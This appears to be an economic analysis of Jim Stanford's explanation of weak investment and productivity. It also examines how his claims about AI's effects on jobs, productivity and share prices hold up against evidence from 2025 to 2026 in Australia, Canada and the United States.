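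The Commission's tax plan would cut the company rate to 20% for firms with turnover under $1 billion and add a 5% tax on cash flow, which lets firms deduct new investment immediately. This deduction resembles the faster write-offs Stanford supports. Based on its modelling, the Commission estimates that the plan would raise investment by $7.4 billion, or less than 0.3% of GDP, and productivity by 0.4%. Investment has fallen by more than 3% of GDP, so even on these estimates the plan would reverse less than a tenth of the fall.

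Treasury gives more weight to competition. The four largest firms in an average industry increased their share of sales from about 40% in 2002–03 to 43% in 2018–19, and fewer new firms now enter the market. Investment has also fallen most among the more productive firms. Weak competition could explain this, since a leading firm with few challengers has less reason to expand. Treasury cites research finding that restoring competition to its level in the early 2000s could raise GDP by 1% to 3%. That would help, but productivity is about 11% lower than if it had grown at its long-run rate of 1.6% a year over the past decade.

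Both Treasury and Oxford Economics' *Unpacking Australia's dwindling productivity growth* (2025) also point to slower technological progress and the growth of health, education and other non-market services. Treasury cites a Reserve Bank estimate that these services subtracted 0.3 percentage points a year from productivity growth between 2017–18 and 2023–24, twice as much as in the previous decade, an increase of about 0.15 points. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Danielle Wood on what Australia gets wrong about productivity*, productivity growth slowed from 1.3% a year in 2005–2015 to 0.4% in the most recent decade. The shift to these services seems to explain only about a sixth of that slowdown, though the periods don't match exactly.

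Stanford replies to the business lobbies that governments have already tried their remedies. Profits rose and union power fell, yet investment declined. Canada is his better example, because it cut business taxes substantially and machinery investment still fell by a third relative to GDP. This shows that tax cuts were not enough to prevent the decline, but investment might have fallen further without them, and neither country's record isolates the effect of these policies.

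The slowdown is also international, which weakens explanations that blame Australian policy. Wood said in 2026 that "investment just hasn't really recovered anywhere" since the financial crisis, according to Cyber Daily's *Productivity Commission says the productivity slump can be cured by AI* (2026). Neither Australia's company tax nor its treatment of unions can explain weak investment in Europe. Stanford could answer that many rich countries weakened labour protections at around the same time, but so much else changed in those decades that the timing proves little.

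Too little investment and too little technological progress are the hardest explanations to separate. Economists usually measure progress by multifactor productivity, which is the growth left over after they account for additional labour and capital. Stanford rejects this measure because any error in the other figures ends up in it, and because it treats new machinery as mere accumulation of capital. He has a point, since new technology often comes in new equipment, so a firm that delays buying a better machine invests less and also falls behind technically.

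But the explanations make different predictions. If companies have been short of worthwhile projects, a promising new technology should revive investment even if workers' bargaining power doesn't change. If Stanford is right about shareholders and cheap labour, much of the profit from that technology will go to dividends and buybacks, and many employers will still find it cheaper to hire low-paid workers.

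## Has the argument held up since generative AI arrived?

In *Your Job is at Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Stanford (2025) told newspaper readers that AI was unlikely to take their jobs but that a crash in AI shares might. A year later, he looks mostly right about jobs so far and wrong about what AI can do. His productivity argument doesn't depend on his view of AI's abilities, and it still fits Australia and Canada. It fits the United States less well, because investment there has surged and productivity growth has picked up.

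Stanford's December 2025 commentary makes claims about technology, employment and finance that can be true or false independently of one another. He writes that "Few algorithms can do tasks actually performed by humans" and that most AI applications have "dubious productive merit". He expects new kinds of work to offset the jobs that AI eliminates, and says AI "without doubt" already creates more jobs than it destroys. He is also "completely certain" that the enthusiasm for AI shares has no real economic foundation. He expects a recession in the United States when the bubble bursts, with effects that spill over into Canada.

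Stanford seems to have written little about AI since. He republished the commentary in March 2026 on the blog of THECIS, a Canadian innovation centre. Most of the articles that the Centre for Future Work posted between mid-September and mid-November 2026 discuss Canada's trade war with the United States, interest rates or public services, and none is about AI.

### AI can do more than firms use it for

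As of late 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps) often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane et al., 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, cites tests in which each new generation of models completes longer software tasks, as well as the use of AI to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the motion of fluids. Stanford's claim about capability is plainly wrong for programming and a good deal of other office work, though it is still roughly true of plumbing, nursing and cooking.

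But the productivity argument concerns work that machines have actually taken over, and AI's abilities don't replace workers until businesses use them. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, report that 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in 2024–25, up from 6% a year earlier. About 6% of those users, or less than 1% of all businesses, said they had reduced employment because of it. In the United States, Carollo and colleagues found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

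Suppose AI saves 5% of the labour at 12% of firms, and these firms are of average size. The whole economy then saves 0.6% of its labour, or about 0.2% a year if the change takes three years. Nobody could pick out a gain that small from the usual ups and downs of productivity, so rapid progress in AI is compatible with slow growth.

### Could the productivity gains arrive late?

Stanford's figures describe the past, and major technologies have often taken a long time to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity figures. Quiggin (2026), in *Is the AI job apocalypse finally here?*, notes that computers had existed for 40 years by then, and that gains did follow in the 1990s but were short-lived. An economist applying Stanford's test in 1987 could have been right about the 1980s but failed to foresee those gains.

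Observers can also miss a productivity surge that has already begun. In 1998 Paul Krugman predicted that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, points out that the United States was by then well into a productivity boom driven by information technology.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain such delays with the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a major new technology has to retrain its staff, reorganise their work and adapt its software before it benefits. Statisticians count the hours spent on this work but miss much of what it produces, because better organisation isn't sold as a product. Suppose 100 people at a firm produce 100 units a year. If five of them spend a year redesigning the work around AI, output falls to 95 units, so measured productivity falls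 by 5%. If the new arrangement later allows 100 people to produce 115 units, productivity rises by 21% from its low point. On a graph, the fall and rise look like a J.

In this version of the example, AI replaces nobody during the dip, so Stanford would be right about the present, although he could not assume the future will look the same. But suppose AI takes over the ordinary work of those five people while they do the redesign. The firm still employs 100 people and produces 100 units, so its measured productivity doesn't change even though AI now does the work of five. Stanford's first premise fails in that case, because replacement has sped up without raising measured productivity.

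The J-curve objection can be used to explain away almost any disappointing productivity figure. Slow growth can't count against it unless its supporters say how long the dip should last.

Stanford replies that technology will spread slowly even once it works. In his earlier reports, he argues that firms first have to satisfy regulators, pay for equipment and train people. Wyonch (2026), in *From Hype to Output*, also expects the benefits of AI to take time because business adoption in Canada remains limited. If adoption takes decades, productivity may rise gradually, without the sudden acceleration that popular forecasts imply.

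Stanford expected driverless vehicles, one of his examples, to bring change over "multiple decades". Robotaxis now carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities with nobody at the wheel, so the technology works. But operators have expanded city by city, and people still drive the great majority of taxis, buses and trucks. His prediction has held so far, though it is too early to judge a forecast about decades.

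But automating driving is a poor guide to automating office work. A robotaxi company needs a car for every driver it replaces, and permission to run it on public roads. An insurer can subscribe to an AI agent and try it the same day. The insurer may still need months to check the results and retrain staff, but capital costs will hardly slow it down.

In July 2026 hundreds of economists signed an open letter organised by Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, according to the Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say ‘we must act now’ on AI’s economic impact* (2026). They wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that large-scale job displacement was among the risks. The four-sentence letter is about what could happen, so someone could accept everything Jim Stanford says about the 2010s and still sign it.

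### American productivity since 2025

Brynjolfsson thinks the climb in productivity growth has begun. In February 2026 he estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the annual average of 1.4% over the previous decade (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Government statisticians had just cut their count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Employment therefore grew by only about 0.1%, so almost all of the growth in output counts as growth in output per worker.

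The estimate was provisional because economic growth for the last quarter was still a projection. If output in 2025 were 1% lower than Brynjolfsson assumed, productivity growth would drop to about 1.7%, not far above the old average. Brynjolfsson said that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a trend. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, was more doubtful, and wrote that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". He also saw no sign of AI in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven technology giants.

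Later assessments are closer to Slok's view. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis by June 2026, accept that American productivity growth has risen in recent years but attribute most of the rise to causes that predate generative AI. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, sees a small recent gain from AI but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Stephen Brown of Capital Economics found a clearer effect in information and communication technology, where output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. But the sector is a small part of the economy, and Brown thinks overhiring during the pandemic explains its earlier job cuts.

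Stanford can therefore no longer rely on slow growth to rule out faster automation in the United States. But the pickup does not prove that automation has sped up, since productivity can rise for many other reasons. Even growth of 2.7% is a little below the postwar rate.

### What has happened to the jobs that AI could do?

The most detailed Australian study is *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), by the federal employment department (DEWR). It used existing scores of how far generative AI could automate each of 355 occupations to compare employment growth before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. By February 2026, employment had grown by 5.6% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 9.5% in the least exposed fifth. Many of the exposed jobs are clerical, and routine office work was already shrinking as a share of employment, so the study also tested whether the link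 between exposure and growth had changed since 2022. It estimates that an occupation one standard deviation above average in exposure had about 2% fewer jobs than its earlier trend implied.

This result is fragile. It stops being statistically significant if the researchers use either of two other sets of exposure scores, or if they leave the pandemic out of the earlier period. But the shortfall is clearer in recent quarters than just after ChatGPT appeared, as one would expect if firms were gradually putting better AI to use. Programmers don't fit the pattern, because their work is highly exposed, yet Australia had 25% more of them in February 2026 than in November 2022.

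Even if AI caused the whole gap between 5.6% and 9.5%, the effect would barely show in national productivity figures. Closing the gap would take 3.7% more jobs in the most exposed occupations. If those occupations hold about a fifth of all jobs, the extra jobs would equal 0.7% of national employment, or a little over 0.2% a year. Productivity would rise by about that much if the people who would have held those jobs stayed out of work, and by less if they took less productive jobs.

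DEWR also reports weak hiring. Only 4.2% of workers had joined their employer in the previous three months, compared with an average of 5.1% before the pandemic. The drop seems to come from people moving less often between jobs rather than from employers using AI instead of filling vacancies. People without work were still finding it at a higher rate than before the pandemic.

Several large Australian companies announced layoffs in late 2026, and some blamed AI. Quiggin doubts most of these explanations. National Australia Bank denied that AI played a role. It has announced mass layoffs in most years since 2010, but its total employment has stayed the same. Qantas was moving 850 jobs to India and said AI would eventually do that work. Quiggin asks why the airline would set up an operation overseas if it was about to automate the work. However, a company might well offshore jobs first and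 automate them later.

Quiggin sees a more serious threat to Canva, which sells graphic design software by subscription, because people can now ask a chatbot for a poster instead. This kind of displacement may not raise measured productivity. If someone stops paying for Canva and makes the poster for free, Canva's sales and need for staff both fall, and the poster no longer counts as output.

In Canada, Mehdi and Frenette found that employment in the jobs AI could most easily replace grew at about the same rate as other employment between November 2022 and December 2025. But the number of programmers and other coding professionals under 30 stagnated, while the number aged 30 to 49 grew. The Bank of Canada has found signs that job seekers have more trouble entering the occupations most exposed to AI than they did in 2019.

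The American figures are more worrying. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report in which the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. The researchers say employers never hired these workers, rather than laying them off. Layoff rates can stay low during this kind of displacement.

The gap depends heavily on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point more slowly each year after 2019 anyway, most of the gap disappears. The actual fall of about 700,000 white-collar jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million, is harder to dismiss. But the researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree as other possible causes, and the decline began when few firms had put generative AI to serious use.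 More recently, Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that vacancies rose in October by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. The overall hiring rate stayed at 3.4%, so employers had yet to turn these vacancies into extra hiring.

Young workers may be the exception to AI's generally mild effects on employment. DEWR cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other workers. Researchers at SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, find the timing surprising because AI could do so little in 2022, and suggest that remote work may also have played a part. Brynjolfsson said in August 2026 that there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", according to Slashdot's *Stanford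 Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). Jim Stanford agrees with him on this, though they disagree about productivity.

### The data centre boom

Stanford's case also relies on weak investment, but total American business investment is no longer weak. Furman reports that it has reached its highest share of GDP since 1982. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, finds that five technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) spent about $97 billion on capital investment in 2020 and will probably spend more than $800 billion in 2026.

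Most other American investment has been weak, much as Stanford would expect. Excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres, private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, according to Furman, and factory construction fell by 22% in a year. Stanford had already written in the commentary that AI accounted for most of America's apparent lead over Canada in investment. Still, the AI boom gives some support to economists who think companies had lacked worthwhile projects, because investment rose after a promising technology appeared, without any obvious rise in workers' bargaining power.

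Data centres differ from most labour-saving equipment because a few companies build them and many others rent them. Spending on them reflects what technology companies expect to sell, and is a poor measure of how much work AI has replaced so far. Hall (2026), in *AI in Canada*, likewise attributes the early American gains more to spending on data centres and hardware than to the use of AI in production.

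Because firms can rent AI, low investment elsewhere is also weaker evidence against accelerating automation. *The Future Is Now* (Bartlett, 2026) reports that Canada's AI-related investment lagged well behind America's in 2025. That need not stop Canadian firms from using AI. Australian business investment has begun to recover, perhaps partly because of data centres, but is still low by postwar standards. Stanford's premise that investment is weak therefore holds for Australia, but it is less useful for judging office automation than it once was.

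Using the Federal Reserve's economic model, Furman estimated that data centre construction and equipment had raised American GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, because the country imports around three-quarters of what it buys for them. Including the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, he estimated that the boom had raised GDP by 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by 0.3 percentage points, or roughly half a million people. This supports Stanford's claim that AI currently creates more jobs than it destroys, but his "without doubt" is too strong. If AI caused a third of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, and the people who would have held them found no other work, the loss would cancel out the gain.

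Furman's results give less support to Stanford's forecast of a crash that could put "millions of us on the soup line". In his model, if the building boom ended and the gains in AI shares vanished, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, "nothing resembling a recession". Furman warns that this estimate comes from one model. The model treats a bust as roughly a boom in reverse, so it may miss the damage from bad debts. That matters because, by Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, the five companies' capital spending will exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026, and they increasingly depend on leases and private lenders.

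Other economists share Stanford's suspicion of a bubble. Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, argues that the boom cannot last because the productivity gains will disappoint. But the boom seems to have some economic foundation. Carollo and colleagues found that the companies that build AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable share of the American software industry's output. Customers are paying for these companies' products, though perhaps not enough to justify the share prices.
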